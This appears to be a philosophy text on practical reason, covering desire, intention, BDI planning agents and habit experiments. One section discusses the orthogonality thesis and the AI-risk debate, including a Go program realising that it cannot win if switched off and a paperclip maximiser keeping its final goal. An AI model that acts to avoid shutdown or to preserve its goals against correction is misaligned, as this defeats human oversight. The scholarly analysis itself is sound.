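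Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man has no false beliefs. He knows that pain hurts just as much on Tuesdays and that he will be the one feeling it. If he books an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday, he has chosen effective means to what he wants, so nothing is wrong with his preference by Hume's two criteria. Williams could point out that imagining the operation vividly might make the man care about it, but we can suppose that it wouldn't. Parfit still thinks the preference is irrational, because the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is.

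Sharon Street defends the man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She first asks what his life would be like. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, one possibility is that his preferences change at midnight and he regrets booking the operation. He would then be in conflict with himself, plotting all week to make his Tuesday self suffer. Much of his apparent craziness may come from this conflict, which an instrumentalist who values coherence over time can also criticise.

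We could remove the conflict by supposing that the man doesn't mind agony on Tuesdays even while he is in it. But then he may not be making a mistake, because much of what makes agony bad is how much people mind it. Street thinks that someone whose strange values really were coherent would have the reasons that follow from them, and that we find him so hard to imagine because no creature with our evolutionary history is like him. She also accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people, would have reason to torture them.

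Street's defence works best for the man who never minds pain on Tuesdays. Parfit's man minds it when Tuesday comes, and on Monday he knows that he will. An instrumentalist who thinks that only present desires give reasons cannot criticise what he does on Monday. She could appeal to coherence over time, but she would have to explain why he should give any weight on Monday to a desire he doesn't yet have. Nagel explained this by treating reasons as timeless, and it is not obvious that an instrumentalist can do the same.

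Schroeder's theory offers another reply, since on his view a reason's weight doesn't depend on how strongly the person wants anything. Agony on Tuesday would probably interfere with something the man cares about, such as his work or sleep, so he could have a reason to avoid it, even a weighty one. But this reason would be about his work or sleep, and Parfit's point is that the agony itself counts against the operation.

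### Working out what to want

Most people's ends are less definite than the radio man's. Someone who wants a worthwhile career may not know what would count as one, and she has to decide that before she can look for ways to get one. David Wiggins, whom Williams cites along with Kolnai, argued in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975–6) that this is often the hard part of deliberation. A person starts with a vague description of what she wants and looks for a more specific one that she could act on and that would satisfy her.

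An instrumentalist can say that a person choosing between teaching and nursing asks which would satisfy more of her other desires. This would explain much of what she does. But she may also come to think that her original idea of a worthwhile career was shallow, and that she had confused being useful with being admired. If she is right, her reasoning has corrected her end. The instrumentalist will say that she has found out which of two things she wanted more, though it will seem to her that she has learned something about what is worthwhile.

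Elijah Millgram argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people learn what is worth wanting from experience. Someone may get the job she always wanted and find it dull, or go rowing to please a friend and find it absorbing. After rowing a few more times, she concludes that it is worth doing. Millgram thinks this is inductive reasoning like any other, except that its conclusion is about what matters. He takes her enjoyment to be evidence that rowing is worthwhile, much as an object's looking red is evidence that it is red. He thinks people could hardly cope with new circumstances if they could only serve the ends they already had.

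The obvious reply is that she already wanted to enjoy herself and has learned that rowing is a means to enjoyment. Millgram answers that she treats enjoyment as a sign that an activity is worthwhile, not as her goal. This fits how people talk about activities they love. But both accounts predict that she will keep rowing while she enjoys it and lose interest if she stops enjoying it. A Humean has a third account, on which enjoying something causes people to want it without any reasoning. The evidence for Millgram's view is strongest when people generalise to activities they haven't yet tried and can say what the good experiences had in common.

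### Would rational people agree?

Smith, who ties normative reasons to what people would want if they were fully rational, goes further than Williams. Hills notes in *Why Prefer a System of Desires* that Smith is concerned mainly with Williams's claim that people can discover their reasons by deliberating. Smith adds that deliberation includes trying to make one's desires into a more unified system. Suppose a woman wants to visit her father, write to her aunt and help her brother move house. She might realise that all these desires make sense if family is worth caring about. She may then acquire a general desire for the good of her family, and lose her grudge against a cousin because it doesn't fit with that desire.

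People revise their moral principles and their judgements about particular cases in much the same way. Smith thinks that if everyone did this fully and with all the relevant information, they would end up with the same desires about what to do in any circumstances. Williams saw no reason to expect this, because people start from different sets of motivations. Smith replies that moral arguments sometimes bring people to agree, and that this gives us some reason to expect more agreement. He accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no normative reasons of the kind he describes.

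The ideally coherent Caligula is the main difficulty for Smith. Caligula's desires to torture particular people fit under a general desire for suffering, so making them more systematic would only entrench them. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs can be just as unified, but beliefs also have to fit the evidence, which eventually brings people with different starting points closer to agreement. If Millgram is right that experience provides evidence of what is worth wanting, Smith could use that evidence to explain why people's desires would converge. Without something like it, coherence can remove conflicts among Caligula's desires but gives him no reason to want what other people want.

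### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we should not expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to converge on certain ends, even if rational people would. According to his **orthogonality thesis**, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, he imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

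He makes a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that giving a machine any particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the move from this claim about possibility to stronger claims that make hostile AI seem likely.

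The thesis sounds like Humeanism about machines, but Bostrom says that it only "can draw support" from the Humean theory of motivation and does not presuppose it. If beliefs never motivate without desires, a machine could learn any number of truths without acquiring a new goal from them. He gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false:

- The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that its beliefs produced.
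- Being highly intelligent might not require having the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- A highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it plays the part of a belief or a desire.

Bostrom does not assume instrumentalism either. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he avoids the word "rationality". He quotes Parfit's description of a man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, but takes no stand on whether the man is irrational. It is enough for his purposes that the man could be an excellent planner.

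*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses the same man to argue against Bostrom. It argues that he would realise the day of the week doesn't matter if he were fully rational, and that a machine millions of times smarter than John von Neumann might see through a silly goal in the same way. This conflates skill at planning with the ability to see which ends are worth pursuing, which Bostrom separates, unless the first brings the second with it. *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that many combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible if moral truths motivated anyone who grasped them. Bostrom answers that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths.

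### Does the argument for AI risk use two senses of intelligence?

Bostrom's narrow definition protects the thesis, but it may make the thesis less useful in arguments about the dangers of AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
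2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, superintelligence means greatly exceeding humans in virtually every cognitive domain, including thinking about what to aim at. In the second, intelligence is the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

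Using the narrow sense throughout doesn't seem to help. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they are not a threat to humanity, because they consider nothing outside the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could step outside the game in this way could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People can do both. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for them both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

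Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would. But it would need a standard for comparing that goal with others. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider switching to preserving ecosystems. Until it switched, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always decide against it.

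There are exceptions. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its final goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if the machine could do that, its goal would never have been simply to maximise paperclips, but to maximise them until it found something worthier. His answer resembles the Humean claim that Roberta must already have wanted people not to suffer. Both have the same weakness, because one can always describe a change of ends as the result of an earlier, more complicated end. Häggström later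 concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

He gives two reasons why the Go program wouldn't accept that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. The first is that for this program "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", so the claim is false and a superintelligent program would know that. This is unconvincing, because the program could understand what people mean by "better" even if it didn't care. The second is that the program might know that killing everyone would cause great suffering and still have no motivation to avoid it. This reason is better, but it assumes that such knowledge would not motivate the program.

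Häggström therefore admits that his argument would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. The last is especially demanding. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even knowing objective facts about what we ought to do would not settle what to do. Meeting all three conditions would not guarantee our safety either, since Müller and Cannon themselves allow that the moral truth might favour human extinction.

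Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to threaten humanity would have to understand much more than a Go program does. But thinking about one's goals improves them only if there is some standard, other than the goals themselves, by which to judge them. Müller and Cannon recognise that someone could rescue the argument for AI risk by denying that there is such a standard, but they complain that those who warn of the risk have neither openly stated nor defended this view. The dispute about machines therefore depends on whether instrumentalism is true.

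The fact that people often revise their ends does not settle whether reason can assess ends. On Williams's account, people deliberate from loyalties, emotional reactions, projects and habits of evaluation, so they have many possible grounds for questioning any one aim. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have very few. Its goal might survive any amount of reflection, even if a machine with more varied goals would revise them about as often as we do.

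## Intention as a third state, in people and in planning software

People can't deliberate all the time, so at some point they settle on a plan. The belief-desire model has to explain what settling is. One answer is that the person comes to want one option more than the others and believes she can carry it out. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) argued that this answer is incomplete. On his planning theory, an intention is a third kind of state, with a role in people's lives that ordinary desires and beliefs don't have.

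### Two routes to the café

Suppose the woman has arranged to meet a friend at the café at four. She could walk along the canal or up the high street, and she thinks the two routes are equally good. At noon she picks the canal. She has learned nothing new about either route and likes the canal no better than before, but on Bratman's account her state of mind has changed. She has settled the question, so she will tend not to reopen it unless something relevant changes, and when the time comes she will head for the canal without comparing the routes again. She now has to work out what to do if the towpath is too muddy for her shoes. She can also no longer plan to drop off a parcel at the high-street post office on her way.

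People can want two things they know they can't do together, such as walking by the canal and going to the post office, without being irrational. But Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that *intending* to do both would be irrational. Rational intentions have to fit together into a plan that the person could carry out if her beliefs were true, a requirement Bratman calls **strong consistency**.

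Another example comes from Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention*. He intends to fly home on Sunday, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would clash with his plan to meet an old friend, so he doesn't consider it. That leaves a taxi and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. He still chooses between the options based on his desires and beliefs, but his earlier plans determine which options he considers.

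Bratman thinks people need plans like this because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate their actions with other people and with their own future actions. Plans would be little use for either purpose if people kept reopening them. He therefore accepts the surprising result that it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have abandoned on reconsideration. Suppose someone has decided on the theatre instead of a concert, and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. On reconsidering, they might choose the concert, but the time and trouble of thinking it through again could outweigh the benefit. People seldom calculate this. They rely on habits of reconsidering some things and not others, and Bratman considers it reasonable to act on such a habit if it serves a person's desires well enough in the long run.

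### Trying to hit two targets

If intentions are separate states, their relation to doing things intentionally needs explaining. Bratman argues against the natural suggestion that someone does A intentionally only if she intends to do A. He calls this the **Simple View**, and his argument uses a series of video games.

In the first game, he guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and he doubts he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill, in just the way he was trying to, so it seems clear that he hits it intentionally. He then plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that as well. So far these intentions are consistent, because he could have hit both targets.

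Now suppose he knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He gets a reward for hitting either one, and playing both games improves his chances. Again he hits target 1. According to the Simple View, he intended to hit target 1 and also intended to hit target 2, while knowing that he couldn't hit both. Having both intentions would be irrational, but his strategy is rational. Bratman concludes that he hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it. Perhaps he intended to *try* to hit each target.

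A defender of the Simple View could say that all the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. Bratman agrees that this would be the right description if the player had fired a single shot at two targets standing close together. But in Bratman's example, the player watches each target separately, adjusts his aim to it, and stops when he sees that he has hit that target. This seems a good answer. Intending to try and intending to succeed lead the player to do the same things with his hands, but Bratman says they differ in planning. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would have to give up any intention to hit target 2, whereas he can intend to try for both.

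The same distinction applies to side effects. Someone running a marathon may know that she is wearing down her shoes, and if they are a family heirloom, we might say that she wears them down intentionally. But she doesn't intend to wear them down, since she wouldn't look for a rougher road if they were holding up well.

None of this shows that intentions differ from desires. A defender of the belief-desire model can say that the player wants to hit each target and that these desires explain what his hands do. Bratman describes his argument against the model here as indirect. He offers a theory in which intentions are separate states and thinks its plausibility counts against theories that do without them.

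### Reducing intention to judgement or desire

As Ferrero explains in *Intention*, Davidson originally held that there is no separate state of intending. On his 1963 view, someone acts "with the intention of" turning on a light if the right desire and belief cause her action. He changed his mind in "Intending" (1978) because of what he called pure intending. A man may intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it, so there is no action for his desire and belief to have caused. Such an intention can make someone irrational even before she acts on it. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, describes a person who has decided to swim in tomorrow's race and knows that registration is about to close, but doesn't intend to register. She already violates means-end coherence.

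Davidson held that wanting to do something is judging that it would be desirable in some respect, which isn't enough to make doing it sensible. He took intending to do it to be an **all-out judgement** that it is desirable, given what the person expects the future to be like. This adds a state to his earlier theory, but the new state is still an evaluation of the action.

Bratman objects that people can form intentions without judging one option better than another. Ulatowski (2021) reports the argument in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, and it applies to the two routes to the café. An all-out judgement in favour of the canal might mean that the canal is *at least as good* as the high street. But the woman also thinks the high street is at least as good as the canal, so she would intend to take both routes, knowing that she can't. If the judgement means that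 the canal is *better*, she couldn't intend to take either route, because she thinks neither is better, yet she can simply pick one.

Ulatowski replies that Davidson could include a person's plans among the things she takes into account. He also doubts that Bratman's theory does any better, since settling on an option in advance doesn't show that it was the right one. In his example, Colleen expects to find two rows of Pepsi in a shop's fridge and plans to buy the bottle in the left-hand row, but then finds three rows. He thinks that if she can drop her plan on the spot, she had no reason to form it. But Bratman claims that picking an option affects what a person does next, even if her evaluations stay the same, not that it makes the option more desirable. Colleen's plan is useless because nothing else she does depends on which bottle she buys.

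Davidson also compared an intention about the future to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given one's present information. Bratman thinks this comparison obscures people's need for stable plans. A report should change whenever the information does, but a person who revised her plans that readily would have trouble making even simple arrangements.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, attempts a more thorough reduction. He thinks an intention is just a desire in the right circumstances. On his account, someone intends an outcome if:

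- she desires it
- she believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way then would make the outcome more likely
- if she believed the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would cause her to start behaving that way without any further practical reasoning.

So the woman counts as intending to walk by the canal if she wants to walk there, believes it will soon be time to leave, and would set off towards the towpath if she thought it was time.

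The third condition ensures that intentions control what people do. Sinhababu explains the rest using other effects of desire and belief. Desires direct attention to whatever might help satisfy them, so someone who intends to catch a bus will think about the timetable. He thinks people's failure to constantly reconsider their intentions needs little explanation, because they don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either. People avoid incompatible plans because they have beliefs about what they will do. Someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull at noon. Similarly, if the woman believes she will be on the towpath at ten to four, she can't seriously plan to be in the post office then.

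An advantage of this account is that it explains why some intentions are less stable than others. For example, Susie decides to leave Robert, who steals from her. She knows exactly how he will plead with her, but when he does, she changes her mind despite learning nothing new. Sinhababu argues that seeing and hearing Robert strengthens her desire for him, as vivid images generally strengthen desires. He thinks it is unclear how Bratman could explain the difference between her intention and a firmer one.

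Sinhababu's explanation of how people avoid incompatible plans is less convincing. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he often goes into "automatic pilot" on his bike. He doesn't believe that he will stop, because he may well forget. But it would be irrational for him to plan to be home too early to make the stop, and Sinhababu can't explain this by appealing to a belief that Bratman lacks.

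Sinhababu's definition also seems to imply that the player of the linked video games intends to hit both targets, since the player wants to hit each one and acts in a way he thinks makes that more likely. Sinhababu could accept this, as he isn't offering a theory of what makes actions rational. He would then have to deny that it is always irrational to have intentions you know can't all succeed.

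It is also unclear how Sinhababu should explain the choice between the two routes. The woman's desires for them are equally strong, so neither desire seems able to produce the intention. He discusses a similar case, in which Tanya switches between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar because small fluctuations keep changing which desire is stronger. This suggests that the woman could easily switch back to the high street at one o'clock, whereas Bratman would expect her to stick with the canal. If she has told her friend to meet her at the lock, both can agree that she will stick with it, because she now also wants to avoid leaving him waiting. They disagree about what she will do before anything else depends on her choice, and neither provides data about this.

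Michael Ridge tried to close this kind of gap by adding a desire not to deliberate further unless new information comes to light. Sinhababu objects that such a desire would make people watch their own minds for signs of deliberation, whereas they usually just stop thinking about the matter. Mintoff complains more generally in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (2002) that some reductions attribute overly complex motives to people.

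### Whether the agent has gone missing

Other critics think the belief-desire model leaves out the person herself. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. The addict wants the second desire to move him, but he acts on the first. A desire and a belief cause him to take the drug, as the model requires. Yet Frankfurt thinks the addict is a helpless bystander, because he acts against his **second-order volition**, a desire about which of his desires should move him.

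David Velleman extended this complaint to ordinary action in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). In the standard account, desires and beliefs cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. Velleman objects that this seems to make the person only the place where these events happen. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement and answering him more and more sharply until they part in anger. Later he realises that he had resolved, without noticing, to end the friendship. His resolution caused what he said, but it seems to him that his resentment was speaking, rather than he himself. If that is right, adding intentions to the belief-desire model doesn't explain the person's own part in the action, so Bratman's theory also needs something more. Bratman later suggested that people govern themselves through policies about which of their desires to treat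 as reasons.

A Humean can instead appeal to further desires. Velleman himself assigned the agent's role to a motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Sinhababu uses second-order volitions to explain how people can sometimes choose the reason for which they act. Suppose an author could write a book for the satisfaction of writing it or for a kind of immortality. A strong enough desire not to write for the sake of immortality can hold him back until the desire for satisfaction moves him by itself.

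This explanation also allows for failure. Jane, who is poor, has received a marriage proposal from a kind, rich, elderly king. She would like to marry him for his kindness alone, but she knows she would have turned down a commoner who was just as kind. She can't choose kindness as her only reason, because her desire for a kind husband is too weak to motivate her without the money.

Gary Watson raised the main difficulty for this approach in 1975. A second-order volition is also a desire, so it is unclear why it would represent the addict any better than his craving does. The best Humean answer is probably that the desire to stop fits with much more of what he cares about, such as his health, his work and his children. On this view, no extra thing in him is the agent, and an action can be more or less fully his own. People do talk this way about addiction and about things they said in anger,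 so I don't think this is a serious problem.

### A robot with intentions

Bratman thinks intentions are useful because people have to act in a changing world with limited time to think. Designers of robots face the same problem. In "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in formal logic, using what they called a **persistent goal**. An agent has a persistent goal that p if:

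- it believes that p is false now
- it has the goal that p be true later
- it will keep that goal at least until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

Cohen and Levesque define intending an action, roughly, as having a persistent goal of doing it in the belief that one is about to do it. The belief condition rules out doing it by accident. They also define a weaker version, in which the agent can give up the goal if it loses its reason for having it, for instance because a customer cancels an order.

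Although Bratman inspired this definition, it is a kind of reduction, since it constructs intention from beliefs, goals and how long the goals last. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead treated intention as a basic state in 1991, alongside belief and desire. Programs designed along these lines have a **belief-desire-intention architecture**, or BDI for short. Rao and Georgeff later described how such a program runs, and reported using the approach in a system for managing air traffic that was undergoing trials at Sydney airport. The program repeats a loop, which in a simplified form goes like this:

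1. Update beliefs using new information.
2. Generate options, usually from a library of plans written by the programmer.
3. Filter out options that conflict with current intentions.
4. Commit to one of the remaining options, which becomes an intention.
5. Execute the next step.
6. Reconsider, dropping intentions that the agent has achieved or believes impossible.

For example, a robot might be carrying a parcel that is due at an office by three o'clock. The east and west corridors are equally long, and the program has picked the west one because it came first in a list. At ten to three, the robot's camera detects a locked gate, and the program adds the belief that the west corridor is closed. It then generates three options: taking the east corridor, waiting at the gate, and going to the basement to collect mail, which someone has just requested. Going to the basement would make the parcel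 late, so the program filters out that option without assessing how important the mail is. It estimates that the east corridor will take four minutes and cannot estimate when anyone will unlock the gate, so it commits to the east corridor. The robot turns round and moves a metre. The program then drops the intention to use the west corridor, but keeps the intention to deliver the parcel, because the robot hasn't delivered it yet and still can.

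The program could also check at the end of every cycle whether delivering the parcel is still the best thing to do. It might find that the mail was urgent, but the robot would stand still while the program ran the check.

### How often to reconsider

Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a way to study this trade-off. Tileworld is a simulated robot in a simulated environment that changes unpredictably, and researchers can adjust both. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for reconsidering to depend largely on the environment.

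Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used a simplified Tileworld, a grid where holes appear and later disappear, and the agent scores points by reaching a hole in time. "Bold" agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" agents reconsidered at every opportunity. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents tended to do better because the bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared and missed new ones nearby.

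These results support Bratman's explanation of why intentions should be stable. An agent that could think instantly would lose little by reconsidering at every step, so stability is useful mainly to agents that need time to think. The results also suggest that no single degree of stability is rational in every situation.

Bratman adds that a policy for reconsidering plans can be right for a robot but wrong for a person. A designer can choose whichever policy works best in the long run, and the robot will follow it even when doing so is a mistake. But if it is obvious to a person that she would do better to change her plan, she can't sensibly keep to it just because keeping to plans is a good habit. Bratman compares doing so to what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", obeying a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

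He illustrates the difference with a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill but not kill you. In Edward McClennen's version, a machine also checks that you are capable of going through with it. Any payment will arrive before the time comes to drink, so you will have no reason to drink by then. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention. McClennen recommends a policy of carrying out such plans anyway, since people with this policy would get the money. Bratman rejects this policy for people who reflect on what they are doing, but conjectures that it might be a good one to build into a machine.

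### From the robot back to people

A working BDI program shows that Bratman's theory is clear enough to implement. Intentions that play the roles he describes can guide a robot down a corridor without any mysterious act of will. But this doesn't show that people's intentions are separate from their desires and beliefs. Sinhababu accepts that we could build artificial intelligences whose intentions aren't composed of beliefs and desires, and denies only that human beings are like this.

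A programmer could also make the robot just as persistent without a separate list of intentions, for example by having the program subtract a few points from the expected utility of any change of course. The robot would then stick to the west corridor until it had a good enough reason to switch. Someone watching it might be unable to tell which design it had, so we can't learn which design people resemble more closely by measuring how well robots perform.

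The loop would not satisfy Velleman either. Each step is one state causing another, so anyone who thinks the standard account of human action leaves out the agent will think the loop does too. The programmer has also decided in advance which states to call beliefs, desires and intentions. A system that learns its behaviour through training may have no such labels, so researchers need another definition of intention, such as the "intention quotient" that Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes in *Towards Responsible AI* for assessing whether an autonomous system caused harm intentionally.

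## What experiments on animals and people show about wanting

We can't directly observe a rat's beliefs and desires either. If a hungry rat presses a lever for food, it may want the food and believe that pressing will produce it. Or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the response, because food has often followed pressing. In both cases, the rat will keep pressing while food keeps coming. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised an experiment to tell these explanations apart.

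Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later defined goal-directed action in terms of this experiment. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that, for an action to be goal-directed, the animal must know that the action produces the outcome and must use its current evaluation of the outcome to decide whether to act. This definition is very close to the belief-desire model, but it makes a testable prediction. A rat that presses because it wants the food should press less once it stops wanting the food.

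### Spoiling the food

In a typical version of the experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then remove the lever and make the pellets unappealing, for example by giving the rats lithium chloride, which causes nausea, when they eat the pellets. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes a comparison group that goes through a similar procedure with a different food. Finally, the rats get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

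Withholding the food is essential because, if pressing still delivered pellets, the rats could learn from the nasty pellets to press less without knowing that pressing produced them. With the food withheld, the rats have never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked. To press less, they have to combine what they learned about the lever with what they have since learned about the pellets.

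After moderate training, rats press the lever less than the comparison group. But Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing for food that had made them ill. Psychologists call this behaviour a **habit**. In their account, the lever and its surroundings now trigger the pressing directly, so the value of the food no longer matters.

Researchers have repeated this result many times in rats, but goal-directed action doesn't always come first. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), letting rats eat their fill of the food beforehand reduced pressing in those with 16 training sessions but not in those with two or eight. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), by contrast, mice with limited training already pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of free access to it.

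A defender of the belief-desire model can say that an overtrained rat isn't acting intentionally, so the model doesn't apply to it. People do similar things. A woman who has walked to the same café every morning for years may set out for it the day after it closes, although she read the notice on the door. If asked why, she would probably say she wanted coffee, and she might be wrong. The model would be empty if its defenders called an action unintentional whenever it failed to fit. They can avoid this by using the devaluation test to check separately whether an action depends on its outcome. How much of what people do would pass the test is an empirical question.

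### Looking for habits in people

Psychologists have found it hard to produce the overtraining effect in people, but Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009. Their participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips, for one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days pressed as much as before.

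Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments to show that longer practice makes people keep responding when they no longer gain anything by it, and failed each time. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. When the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, students in both groups mostly stopped responding to its signal. Their responses fell by an average of 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. Another experiment used fictitious coins, some of which became worthless in a "stock market crash". People were no worse at ignoring the worthless coins when they had practised earning them 160 times instead of 32.

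Two of the remaining attempts closely copied Tricomi's experiment, one in New York and one in Amsterdam. The New York participants who trained for three days pressed about 8,600 times on average, and those who trained for one day pressed about 1,900 times. Both groups pressed less for the snack they were full of, and the extra training made no detectable difference to how much they cut back.

Two later replications also found no effect of training, but in both, most people failed to adjust to the change in the food's value, however long they had trained. The researchers suggested that the task produces habits so readily that one day of training is enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose instead that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who is full knows she won't have to eat what she wins. She may want to save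 it for later or get a good score, or she may just be bored.

To rule out such motives, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money as the reward, then changed one outcome so that it lost money instead of earning it. Among 107 students, extra training again made no difference to how much people cut back. A cluster analysis divided them into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. Those who adjusted less also tended to rate the money-losing outcome as more pleasant, which suggests that some had not understood that it now lost them money. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two replications, they found that people's pressing there also depended on how much less they liked the snack after eating it.

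One can always save a belief-desire explanation by adding another desire, as Hume did with his calm passions. Here, though, people's ratings provide some independent evidence of the desire or misunderstanding. The evidence is not strong, because the correlation between ratings and behaviour was modest (0.32) and the analyses of what explained it were mostly exploratory.

Laboratory training may also be too short to form habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new one. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) therefore moved the experiment to people's phones. Participants could open an app at any time to dig for gold worth real money. On one day, they got a message that their warehouse was full, so further gold was worthless, although each visit still had a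 small cost. People who got this message on the tenth day cut their visits less than people who got it on the third. But when Gera and colleagues calculated how far each individual had adjusted, the averages for short and long training were almost identical, at 0.47 and 0.45.

All these experiments change the value of the outcome, which corresponds to the desire. Researchers can also change what a person ought to believe by reversing the connection between response and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test does not reveal habits in people either (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

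Other tasks have been more successful. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes one that produced inflexible responses in people within a single session of about an hour. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a task in which people responded out of habit when they had to answer quickly but showed goal-directed control when they had longer to prepare. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports that time pressure reveals habits in some kinds of task but not in others. The most likely explanation of these mixed results is that people do acquire habits in the laboratory but can override them if they have a moment to think. If so, a person's desires and beliefs can control her action even when practice has given her a habit of doing something else.

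### Learning with and without a model

Computer scientists who study learning from reward draw a similar distinction. A **model-based** learner represents what each action leads to and works out which action is best from the current value of the results. A **model-free** learner just keeps a score for each action and updates it after each attempt. In a simple version, the new score is:

Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

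Here Q(a) is the old score for action a, r is the reward received, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The part in square brackets is the **reward prediction error**, the reward minus the old score. If pressing a lever has a score of 0.5, α is 0.2 and the rat gets a reward of 1, the score rises to 0.6.

The score does not record what the reward was, so if the rat then learns, away from the lever, that the pellets make it ill, the score for pressing stays at 0.6. A model-based rat would multiply the probability of getting a pellet by the pellet's new value, as in the expected utility formula, and stop pressing at once.

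In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task to find out which method people use. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink pair of options 70 per cent of the time and to a blue pair 30 per cent of the time, while B does the reverse. The person then chooses one option from the pair, and that option may pay money. The chances of a payment drift slowly, so the person always has something to learn.

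Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue pair (a 30% chance), and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a win. A model-based learner raises her estimate of the blue pair's value and takes into account that B leads there 70% of the time. If that estimate rises by 0.1, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so she becomes more likely to switch to B.

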